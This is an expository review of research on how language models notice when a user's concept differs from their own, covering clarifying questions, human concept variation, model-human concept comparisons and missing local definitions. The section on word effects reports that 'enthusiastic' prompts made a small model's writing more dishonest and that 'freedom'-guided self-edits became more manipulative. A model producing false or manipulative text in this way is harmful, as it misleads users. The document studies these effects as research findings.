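# Training language models to notice when a user's concept differs from their own

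## What does it mean for a user's concept to differ from a model's?

People instruct language models in ordinary words, which don't cover the same cases for everyone. A concept mismatch arises when a user and a model apply the same word to different cases in a way that matters for the task. Research on training models to notice such mismatches draws on the psychology of concepts, work on confidence, and a larger literature on clarifying questions, which a model asks before acting to find out what the user meant. Most of the literature on clarifying questions deals with a related problem, instructions that leave out a detail.

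*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The requester pictures less text and bold, simple shapes, but the system returns bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons. Both posters fit the request, which has no obvious gap. The requester can see only that the result looks wrong and has to work out why. The problem might be the colours, the lettering, the amount of text or the whole idea of what five-year-olds like. A follow-up such as "make it less childish" may change colours that were fine and leave the text as dense as before.

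### Neighbouring problems

Several different problems produce a poster that the user did not want.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | An instruction has two or more distinct readings | "Put the bat at the top", when the artwork includes both an animal and a baseball bat |
| Underspecification | An instruction leaves out a detail that the work requires | "Print the poster", with no paper size |
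| Vagueness | A word has one meaning but no sharp edge | "Use large letters" |
| Concept mismatch | User and model apply the same word to different cases, in a way that matters for the task | "Appealing for a five-year-old": sparse and bold for the user, busy and bright for the model |
| Missing concept | The user relies on a term or distinction for which the model has no corresponding concept | "Make it a hallway poster", the staff's own term for a poster that a child can read from across a corridor |

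Philosophers of language have long distinguished ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of an ambiguous word, because it has two meanings, and "bald" as an example of a vague one, because it has borderline cases. A speaker with three sisters who says she is visiting "one of my sisters" is clear but underspecific, because she doesn't say which sister. Context often supplies the missing detail. "I ordered filet mignon" doesn't specify raw or cooked, but only someone who ordered it in a restaurant would complain if it arrived raw.

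A single word can have more than one of these properties. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after a reader settles on emotional harm, some cases remain unclear. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) treats the border between vagueness and underspecification as a matter of degree, defining the "softness" of a description as the diversity of valid interpretations it permits.

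Machine-learning research uses the labels more loosely. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that classified the same question, about Gwen Stacy's real name in a Spider-Man film, as quite different kinds of ambiguity. The paper's own simplified scheme puts questions containing unfamiliar names under "semantic ambiguity", along with words that have several meanings. This groups a missing concept with a word like "bat", although a model can only choose between meanings it already has.

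*LHAW* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between semantically ambiguous requests, which have several readings that each lead to a complete answer, and underspecified ones, which nobody could complete without further information. The poster request would count as ambiguous by that test, which makes some sense, since an observer who knew both pictures could list them as two readings. But ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification are properties of an instruction, and a careful third party can find them by reading it. A mismatch is a relation between two parties, so the same request would produce none if it went to a designer who shared the requester's picture. Subramonyam and colleagues accordingly list those three properties as sources of divergence that communication can introduce even between collaborators who started with much the same understanding.

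Ordinary ambiguity also depends on the reader. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call the full set of correct answers the question's world ambiguity, and the subset that a given model can produce its model ambiguity. On a collection of ambiguous trivia questions, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the average number available. A model that knows about only one of the films has no alternative to notice, so a training method that rewards it for weighing alternatives cannot help it with this question.

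The same difficulty arises for whole categories when the user or the model lacks a concept entirely. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Some concepts belong only to humans and others only to machines, perhaps including the pattern behind the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The paper also assumes, without trying to prove it, that even the shared concepts would differ on close inspection. Comparisons of how people and models sort the same cases are better evidence. A model that lacks a concept answers with the nearest one it has, so a missing concept will often look like a mismatch from outside. The repair is different because a missing concept, such as "hallway poster", needs a definition or some examples before anyone can argue about which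 cases it covers.

### What counts as a concept

Cognitive scientists use "concept" in a stricter sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to something in the world, and calls the information a thinker uses to recognise and reason about that thing a "conception". People can hold badly mistaken conceptions and still share the concept. For example, someone who thinks arthritis occurs in muscles has a mistaken conception of arthritis but is still thinking about arthritis.

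Training or testing a model against a definition of that kind would require first settling what a model's words refer to. A looser, observable definition works better: a concept is whatever a person or model uses to decide which cases a word covers, and two concepts differ to the extent that they sort cases differently. Comparing how the arthritis patient and a doctor sort cases reveals a difference, but it doesn't show whether the patient has a private meaning for the word or is making a mistake. A model that notices the difference therefore should not necessarily adopt the patient's usage.

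### A formal picture

Let u(x) be 1 if the user would apply the word to case x and 0 if not, and let m(x) be the same for the model. The mismatch is the set of cases where u(x) ≠ m(x). The standard measure of such a set in learning theory is the learner's error, which Roth defines in *Explaining ML Generalization* as the probability that the learner's concept disagrees with the target concept on a case drawn at random from those the task supplies. If the user's concept is the target, the model's error is the share of cases on which the user and model disagree.

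Some disagreements cost more than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, handles this with a table of costs, one for each combination of predicted and true class, and picks the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Combining the two ideas:

weighted mismatch = sum, over all cases where u(x) ≠ m(x), of p(x) × c(x)

Here p(x) is how often the task meets case x, and c(x) is what a wrong sort of that case costs the user.

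Suppose a shop manager asks an assistant to list the "inactive customers" in a table of 1,000 accounts. The manager means customers who have not ordered for twelve months, but the model selects accounts whose status is not "active". Systems that turn such questions into database queries already define "active" in different ways. An example in the instructions in *MEM-SQL* (2026) maps "active users" to users with an engagement time above zero, while a worked example in *SDAM* (2026) selects "active customers" by a status field.

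| | Model: inactive | Model: not inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager: inactive** | 150 | 90 |
| **Manager: not inactive** | 30 | 730 |

The mismatch set holds 120 accounts, or 12% of the table. The manager would have listed 240 customers and the model lists 180, so comparing only the totals shows a gap of 60, half the actual number of mismatches.

If the list is for a discount coupon, a lapsed customer who gets no coupon might cost $5 in lost profit, and a needless coupon might cost $2. The mismatch then costs 90 × $5 + 30 × $2 = $510, or 51 cents per account. If the list is for deleting accounts, keeping a dormant account might cost 10 cents in storage, and deleting a live customer might cost $200. The same 120 accounts then cost 90 × $0.10 + 30 × $200 = $6,009, nearly twelve times as much, almost all of it from the 30 customers who still buy. How often the mismatch occurs also matters.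 If the manager only wanted one salesperson's accounts, and one in a hundred of those fell in the mismatch set, the difference might never come up.

Two rules can differ and still agree on every case in the current data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, describe two definitions of January revenue. One subtracts a refund in the month it occurs, the other in the month of the original sale. They give the same figure if the database has no refunds, but different figures if a January sale is refunded in February. The team checked 192 pairings of a query with a business definition and found 144 in which the query did not implement the definition. In 63 of the 144, about 44%, the query still returned the right number on the current data. The researchers wrote the definitions and the database layout themselves, so the 44% can't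 be taken as an estimate for companies in general, but it shows that a correct answer on current data is weak evidence that a query follows the right rule. The team caught 137 of the 144 mismatches by using eight made-up ledgers chosen to cover the points where definitions could diverge, compared with 127 using a generic choice of ledgers.

### Conceptual misalignment

The formal picture measures how far two concepts diverge but doesn't explain why. Subramonyam and colleagues offer a vocabulary for the reasons. In their account, a "conceptual frame" is the understanding of a concept that a collaborator puts together for one task, and conceptual misalignment is the divergence between two frames. The requester and the system may consider different attributes of the poster. For example, only one of them may think about the amount of text. They may agree that lettering matters but prefer different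 values for it, such as plain and heavy or rounded and playful. They can also differ over relations (whether larger type calls for wider spacing), constraints (whether the pictures must be scientifically accurate) and priorities (whether readability comes before novelty). The formal version of the definition adds the direction in which each side wants to push the result and the broader framing, such as a children's museum display or a birthday invitation. Changing the framing can change many of the other components at once.

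In the paper's definition, an AI system's frame is the working interpretation that guides its output on the task. The frame need not match the model's internal state, and the definition does not assume that AI systems have human-like concepts. If a model explains that it read "appealing" as "bright colours and cartoons", the user can correct that reading, even if the explanation is a poor account of the computation that produced the poster. The framework comes from the literature and from more than 200 hours of discussion among its authors. Its worked cases reinterpret breakdowns in earlier systems, and no experiment in the paper tests whether the vocabulary helps anyone.

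Collaborators' frames need to agree only well enough for the task, and a small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than large differences in background associations. The same is true if we treat a concept as a yes-or-no judgment about each case. A user and a model might both accept a poster with bright colours and very little text. If the model happens to draw that one, their frames still differ, but the task never reveals the difference. Yes-or-no judgments are a simplification here, since one poster can be somewhat more appealing than another. For words like "appealing", it makes more sense to compare how the user and the model rank pairs of posters.

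### Noticing, deciding, asking and using the answer

To repair a mismatch in conversation, a model has to notice that the user may sort cases differently than it does, decide whether the difference matters, ask about it, and use the answer. A failure at any of these steps leads to the same bad poster, so scoring only the finished poster can't show which step failed.

A model can recognise ambiguity, or make good use of a clarification, without reliably asking for one. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but in ordinary question answering they almost always answered without asking what the user meant. The Claude models asked most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, on data-science problems with part of the framing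 removed, such as the measure of success. The agents used the missing information well once they had it, but could not reliably detect when to ask for it. Both results concern ambiguity and missing details. A concept mismatch is probably harder to notice, since the instruction can look complete to both the user and the model.

Deciding whether a difference matters requires estimating what a wrong guess would cost. If the model gives a 20% chance to the twelve-month reading of "inactive customers", using the status field without asking has an expected loss of about $100 for the coupons and $1,200 for the deletions. Either loss is large enough to justify a ten-second question. Sometimes, though, the user does not care. *Position* (2026), which argues for keeping formal languages alongside natural ones, distinguishes unstated preferences from real indifference, as in "use any reasonable color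 scheme". Asking about colours after that instruction is over-asking, which means asking when the answer would not change what the model should do.

*LHAW* classifies gaps in an instruction by running agents on the incomplete task. A gap is "outcome-critical" if the agents consistently fail without the information, and otherwise "divergent" or "benign", depending on how the runs behave and where they end. Disagreement between runs would be a poor way to detect concept mismatch, because a model that applies its own rule consistently will select by the status field every time. Only a comparison with the manager's own sorting reveals the error.

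### Measures

Studies of these abilities report a few standard measures. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests contain a real mismatch, and a detector flags 25 requests, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real mismatches that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that flags every request has perfect recall but only 20% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Accuracy is misleading when mismatches are rare, because a detector that never flags anything is right about 80 of the 100 requests even though its recall is zero.

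Unlike F1, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the researcher sets the threshold for a flag. For a score that should be high when an answer is wrong, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. The same calculation works for a detector of ambiguity, with one ambiguous and one unambiguous question in each pair.

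Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still have a low AUROC. For example, a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes.

A model's confidence in its action is also different from its confidence that it understood the request. The assistant in the customer example could be rightly certain that its query returns every account without an "active" status and still give the manager the wrong list. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents report their uncertainty about the request separately from their confidence in the action, and ask for clarification when uncertainty about the request passes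 a threshold. Across five models, switching between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 changed the average F1 for asking by at most 0.03.

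## How often do people and language models mean different things by the same word?

Any estimate of how often users and models mean different things by a word has to start with how often people differ from each other. Psychologists have measured this for ordinary nouns and found larger differences than most people expect.

### Variation among people

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of common concepts people in the United States hold. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked each of them about a single animal or politician, with questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each participant answered 36 of these questions twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. The researchers repeated the questions to separate stable differences from carelessness, and people gave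 the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

The researchers then grouped the participants for each word so that members of a group gave similar answers. They used a "Chinese restaurant process", which doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. It treats participants like customers who enter a restaurant one by one and either join an occupied table (an existing group) or start a new one. Before the answers are taken into account, the chance of joining a table is proportional to the number of people at it, and the chance of starting a new table is proportional to a constant, which the researchers set to 1. The hundredth customer therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a new table. The answers then shift those odds, so someone who disagrees with every existing group will probably end up in a new one.

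The method has a setting, α, for how noisy people's answers are, which affects how much two people must disagree to be put in different groups. Two members of the same group agree on a question with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). The team set α to 0.16, which makes this probability 88%, the same as the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again. Two people therefore tend to be put in different groups only if their answers differ more than one person's answers vary from one time to the next.

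With up to about 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The starting assumptions alone would produce about five groups among 100 people, so the lowest counts may partly result from the method. However, the team got similar ranges with different starting assumptions.

Some groups are probably too rare to turn up in a sample of that size. To allow for them, the researchers used a formula from ecology that estimates how many species live in an area from the number seen only once or twice. In its basic form, it adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the observed count, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. A word with eight observed groups, four of them with one member and two with two, would get an estimate of about 12. They used a refined version, which gave about 5 to 50 concepts per word, and concluded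 that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns.

The chance that two random people share a concept is more informative than the number of variants, because nearly everyone could hold the same variant. That chance ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, put the figure for penguins at around 12% in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, slightly below the paper's own range for animals. The paper also reports an average agreement between people of 50%, with some words as low as 33%, but these can't be simple rates of agreement. When a question has two answers, such as whale or penguin, two random people agree least often if participants split evenly, and even then they agree about half the time.

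A second experiment used features instead of comparisons. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and another 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but opinions were split on whether seals are graceful. Grouping people by their answers gave 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, close to the first experiment's results even though the task was very different. The researchers acknowledge, though, that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have the same concept of a seal but different concepts of "graceful".

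Participants were mostly unaware of the variation. They guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, even on questions where actual agreement ranged from almost nobody to about 80%. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above 80%. A user who assumes that everyone shares a concept has no reason to define it when talking to a model.

The 12% figure does not measure how often people apply a word to different things. Two people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy will still point to the same birds at a zoo. Susan Gelman, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that people share something, but that what they attach to a word may be much more idiosyncratic than researchers had thought. Those associations matter when a task depends on them, for example when someone asks for a list of graceful animals.

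There is less evidence about the cases themselves. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, an earlier study of 104 people, found that both ordinary and political words had many distinct extensions (the sets of things a word covers). Its participants also overestimated how many others agreed with them. People seem to disagree mostly about cases at the edges of a category. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov's 1973 work on cups and bowls, in which people differed more over unusual shapes than typical ones. A mismatch between a user and a model is therefore more likely to involve an unusual case than a typical one.

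### No single human concept to match

Two random people have a 12% chance of sharing the same concept of a penguin, so no single version can suit most users. If people are grouped by the concept they hold, the chance that two people match is the sum of the squares of the groups' shares of the population. The largest group's share lies between that sum and its square root, which for penguins is between 12% and 35%. A model that copied this group's concept perfectly would still differ from at least 65% of its users on some questions. For an animal at the top of the range, where two people match 70% of the time, the largest group contains between 70% and 84% of people, so copying its concept would be a reasonable default.

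Averaging users' meanings doesn't solve the problem. If half of users think of penguins as heavy and half as light, a model that treats them as medium-weight agrees with neither group. Matching one user's meaning may not be enough either, because people's usage changes with the subject. *Centroid analysis* describes research on 500 Reddit users which found that word meanings differed between individuals and between topics for the same individual. Some words also have meanings specific to a contract or community.

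A model can be very human-like and still misunderstand the person using it. Most comparisons between models and people average over many participants, so they can show whether a model's concepts are unusual by human standards, but not how often they will differ from a particular user's.

### Comparing models with people

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. In one, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", an answer might be a painting, a feeling of awe, or another abstract idea such as creativity. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association. All the models gave more verbal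 associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and inner states.

The models also differed from people in which nouns drew each kind of answer. A model might mention the senses about as often as people overall, but do so for other nouns. The researchers calculated the share of answers in each category for every noun, then correlated the models' shares with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean the shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The best model averaged about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled humans. In a second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model scored 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. A language model sorted the answers in both experiments,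 but when the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation in the first experiment changed by only about 0.01.

The same models did much better when the researchers named a specific dimension. When asked how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to dimensions such as colour, emotion or morality, the best model gave ratings that correlated with people's at about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. The models evidently have much of the information that people use, but it doesn't shape their free associations as it does people's.

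In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined models' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which models represent words, instead of asking the models questions. They used embeddings from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. To compare these with human data, they digitised classic studies from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds.

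To test category boundaries, the researchers grouped the items automatically by embedding and measured the overlap with human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. The models did worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers ranked items by how close each one's embedding was to that of its category name, and these rankings mostly correlated with people's at less than 0.2. The layers that separated categories best were also worse at typicality than the input layer.

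Typicality matters for mismatch because people differ most on borderline cases. A model that identifies a category's core members correctly but its marginal ones poorly would agree with its users about robins and be less predictable on borderline cases. The study doesn't test this directly. It had no task in which models judged whether something is a good example of a bird, and it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings are not available to outsiders.

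Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, also studied internal representations but came to a much more favourable conclusion. Instead of single words, they gave a model descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word described. When the prompt began with 24 worked examples, Llama 3 70B produced the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers treated the model's internal state after processing each description as its representation of the concept, and compared these representations with human judgments.

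The model's representations put objects into the right category, such as animals or food, 91% of the time. They also captured differences of degree, such as how fast different animals are. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the predicted ratings had a median correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings. The weakest results came from a test in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The representations predicted the choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of 68% set by how consistent people are with each other. Errors were most common when people had chosen by colour or texture, about which a model trained only on text is likely to have the least information.

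### Why the verdicts differ

These studies' conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies tested different things. Xu and colleagues used descriptions of mostly concrete objects, which spell out the concept and remove the ambiguity of a word like "bat". Chlapanis and colleagues used abstract nouns without context, for which people's associations depend more on feelings and experience. A user who asks for a "fair" schedule provides more context than a noun alone but much less than a definition, so neither result applies directly to such a request.

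Results also depend on how the model is tested. Shani and colleagues measured typicality by the distance between words such as "robin" and "bird". This simple test can miss information that a different calculation would recover. Both this study and one by Xu and colleagues found that models capture broad categories well, and the two disagreed mainly about gradations within a category. A low score could mean that the model lacks a distinction or that the test failed to find it.

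An older experiment shows how much a single model's results can depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) measured the similarities among 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles and amphibians, in three ways. Participants listed features, chose which of two words was closer to a third, or rated the similarity of pairs. The human results agreed well across tasks. Each task's map of similarities accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in another's, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgments from Americans.

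GPT-3's results depended much more on the task. Its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the human ones, but its pairwise ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in its own results from the other two tasks. A researcher would have concluded that GPT-3's concepts were close to human from the feature lists alone, but not from the ratings alone. GPT-3 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The gap between listing and rating in *The Grounding Gap* suggests that results still depend on the task, although in that paper the ratings were more human-like than the lists.

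The human benchmark can also mislead. Its ceiling of 0.97 compares averages over groups, and averaging cancels individual differences, so the ceiling is consistent with a 12% chance that two people share a concept of a penguin. If two people's ratings correlate at only 0.3, the standard formula puts the correlation between the averages of two groups of 30 people at (30 × 0.3)/(1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 0.93. A model could therefore match the group average closely and still disagree with most individuals. For the same reason, a model that falls short of the ceiling may be no further from a typical user than another person would be. Comparing the model with individual people would settle the question.

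A model's behaviour on a task matters more than the geometry of its internal representations to someone who wants to know whether it will carry out a request as intended. Xu and colleagues note that a model doesn't necessarily use the representations they found when it produces ordinary text. Picture-naming games between people and models are closer to real use, as is research on how a single word in a prompt affects the model's output.

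### What a word does to a model's output

*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) studies words like "enthusiastic" and "witty", which people put in prompts to change the style of a text. It defines a word's "operational semantics" as how a model adjusts its output when the word is in the prompt. If a user asks for an enthusiastic article, the model's operational semantics match the user's expectations when the article is energetic, but not when it also contains false claims.

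Checking every possible effect of every word would require generating a huge number of texts, so the researchers built a tool, the thesaurus error detector, that looks for likely problems and tests only those. It starts with a pair of prompts, such as "write an article about cats" and "write an enthusiastic article about cats". The model answers the second prompt, and the tool calculates how likely the model would have been to write that same answer in response to the first.

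The next step uses a gradient, which shows how a small change to each of many numbers would affect a result. The numbers here are the embedding of the first word or word fragment in the plain prompt, and the result is the log-probability of the enthusiastic answer:

effect of "enthusiastic" = ∇ log p(enthusiastic answer | plain prompt)

The gradient points in the direction that would make the enthusiastic answer more likely without adding the word "enthusiastic", so it is a rough numerical summary of what the word does. A gradient from a single prompt about cats would mix the effect of the word with the effect of the subject, so the tool averages the gradients over 100 prompts on different subjects.

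The tool can compare any two words by the angle between their averaged gradients. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To keep only the clearest pairs for Llama 3 8B, the researchers counted two words as similar if they scored at least 0.98 and dissimilar if they scored below −0.5. The result is a thesaurus of the model's own usage, in which two words are synonyms if they push the output in the same direction.

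The researchers then compared this thesaurus with people's expectations. Ten online annotators looked at the pairs that the model treated as clearly similar or dissimilar, 1,260 out of a possible 27,084. For each pair, three of them said whether asking for one quality should be expected to produce more of the other. A pair counted as expected or unexpected only if all three agreed. Comparing the two thesauruses gives four outcomes:

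| | Model treats the words as similar | Model treats the words as dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect one to bring the other** | No clash | Inadequate update: a "thorough" text is not more "detailed" |
| **People don't expect it** | Unexpected side effect: an "enthusiastic" text is more "dishonest" | No clash |

The last step tests each predicted clash on the model's actual output. The model writes one text with the word in the prompt and one without, and GPT-4 judges which text is, for example, more dishonest. The researchers repeated this over many prompts and recorded how often the predicted effect appeared.

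When asked for "enthusiastic" writing, Llama 3 8B produced text that was more dishonest than the plain version 97% of the time. In one article about the James Webb Space Telescope, it wrote that the telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, possibly a sign of life. Requests for "humorous" writing made the text more inaccurate 100% of the time, and requests for "playful" writing made it more harmful 95% of the time. With Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, "witty" writing was more disrespectful in 98% of comparisons.

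The 97% is how often GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic version to be the more dishonest of the two. The difference might be as small as an exaggerated headline, so 97% of the enthusiastic articles didn't necessarily contain lies. GPT-4's judgments were reasonably close to people's. In a check of 200 examples, three annotators all agreed on about 75%, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97% of those.

A judge who sees no real difference between the texts may still pick one, so some effects would appear even if the gradients were useless. To account for this, the researchers also tested pairs that people found unexpected but that the model's thesaurus had not singled out. For Llama 3 8B's writing, the predicted effect appeared in 80% of comparisons on average for the clashes and 48% for these other pairs. It appeared at least nine times out of ten for 57% of the clashes and 10% of the other pairs. Inadequate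 updates were harder to find. The predicted failure appeared in 28% of comparisons on average, compared with 12% for pairs chosen without the gradients.

The method can show that a model's behavior differs from what people expect, but not why. Llama 3 8B may have learned from advertisements and promotional articles that enthusiastic writing exaggerates, which would be a real mismatch over the meaning of "enthusiastic". Or it may make more mistakes when it writes in a livelier style. Discussing the word's meaning could fix a mismatch, but it wouldn't prevent those mistakes. In either case, the user gets inaccurate text that nobody would have thought to rule out in advance.

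These differences can also affect training. In Constitutional AI, a model edits its own answers to fit written principles and then trains on the edits. The researchers tried phrases from Anthropic's published principles for Claude on the two smaller models. When Mistral 7B edited its answers to promote the "value of freedom", the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time. A language model checking the edits might miss this, because it may accept a manipulative answer as a good example of valuing freedom. Asking people about pairs of words avoids this problem and is cheaper than asking them to read thousands of answers.

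### Do newer models behave the same way?

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were small when they came out and are now several generations old. Their results show that this kind of gap can happen, but not how common it is in the models people use today.

The closest later work, *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), tests a related question with a different method. The researchers surveyed 127 papers on chatbots and picked out 12 style words that developers often put in prompts, such as "concise", "friendly" and "expert". They gave each word to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, then had Qwen3-8B compare the answers with ones given without the style word on all 12 qualities. Qwen3-8B judged the answers to "Please be concise" more expert only 26% of the time and more helpful only 23% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

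Some effects ran in only one direction. Asking for an expert answer made the answer seem more efficient in 66% of comparisons, but asking for an efficient answer made it seem more expert in only 35%. A thesaurus that lists two words as either similar or dissimilar can't represent this asymmetry, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method.

A user who notices a side effect can sometimes fix it by adding another word, but that word can have side effects too. When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B to be both concise and expert, its answers seemed more expert than the plain ones 71% of the time, up from 28% with "concise" alone. But the share that seemed more concise than the plain ones fell from 81% to 48%, so they were no longer noticeably more concise. "Polite" and "efficient" did not conflict this way in Qwen3-8B, where adding "efficient" also made the answers seem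 more polite.

These results don't replicate the finding about enthusiasm and dishonesty. "Enthusiastic" was not among the 12 words, the researchers did not survey people about what they expected, and many users would accept that a shorter answer shows less expertise. A small model also judged all the replies, and it judged them singly rather than in full conversations. The comparison between models is more useful. GPT-5-mini, the most recent of the three, showed only weak effects in task-oriented conversations, while Qwen3-8B showed strong effects in both task-oriented conversations and everyday chat. This suggests some of the side effects may shrink in better models, although one small commercial model is weak evidence.

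Repeating the full earlier study on a leading commercial model would require access to its weights to compute the gradients. But the final comparison needs only the model's output. Anyone can ask a current model for plain and enthusiastic versions of the same hundred articles and check whether the enthusiastic ones contain more false claims.

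## Do models notice when a word has a meaning they lack?

A local meaning is one that a particular document, group or person gives to a term. In many online games, a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the others, and a contract might use "Trademarks" only for the names on a list at the back. When a model knows nothing about the document or group, it can't rely on shared understanding to work out the meaning. It needs the definition, and it needs to notice if the definition is missing. The best current models can follow a simple definition almost perfectly, but their answers give little sign that one is missing.

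### Answering with and without the definition

The most direct test comes from Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. They gave models multiple-choice questions whose right answers depend on a local definition, and asked each question with and without that definition. Some questions used vocabulary they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The rest came from three real sources: commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the manual of a decentralised exchange, a service for trading cryptocurrency without a central operator.

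One of the contracts is a distribution agreement that limits "Trademarks" to the names in Exhibit A. A different clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. When asked about this, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly if it saw only the reporting clause, and correctly if it also saw the definition. The clause makes sense with the ordinary meaning of "trademarks", so nothing in it shows that the contract uses a narrower one.

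Models often see only part of a long document, because many systems search it and pass the model only a few passages that look relevant. When Wu and Xiao ran such searches on the contracts, the passages included the needed definition in only 29% to 44% of cases.

The OpenAI models usually follow a new definition when the prompt gives one, so an inability to follow definitions doesn't explain their errors. On 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning, GPT-6-astra used that meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used it only 63% of the time. These prompts are short and state the new meaning explicitly, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations.

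Without a definition, the models tended to use a word's usual meaning. The synthetic vocabulary shows this most clearly because the researchers decided in advance which common words would get a new meaning, which would keep their old one, and which words to invent.

| Kind of word | GPT-6-astra: wrong answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash: wrong answers | DeepSeek errors repeated in all ten new samples | DeepSeek errors that survived a majority vote |
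|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% | 44% | 65% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% | 30% | 58% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% | 33% | 43% |

Invented words are the rarest of the three, but both models made fewer mistakes on them than on common words with a new meaning. A model has to work out the meaning of an invented word from the surrounding text, but for a familiar word it already has a meaning that seems to fit.

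The researchers deliberately chose meanings that clash with the usual ones, so the 36.5% is not an estimate for ordinary documents. GPT-5.6-terra got an estimated 13.2% of the contract questions wrong without the definition. GPT-6-astra got 14.8% of questions about Reddit glossary terms wrong and 14.3% of questions about other words from the same communities, so the local meanings seem to have added almost no difficulty. It may have learned much of the slang in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 34.3% of the glossary questions wrong, against 23.5% of the others. On two existing tests of contract reading, adding definitions raised scores by at most about one percentage point. How often real work depends on a missing definition is still unknown.

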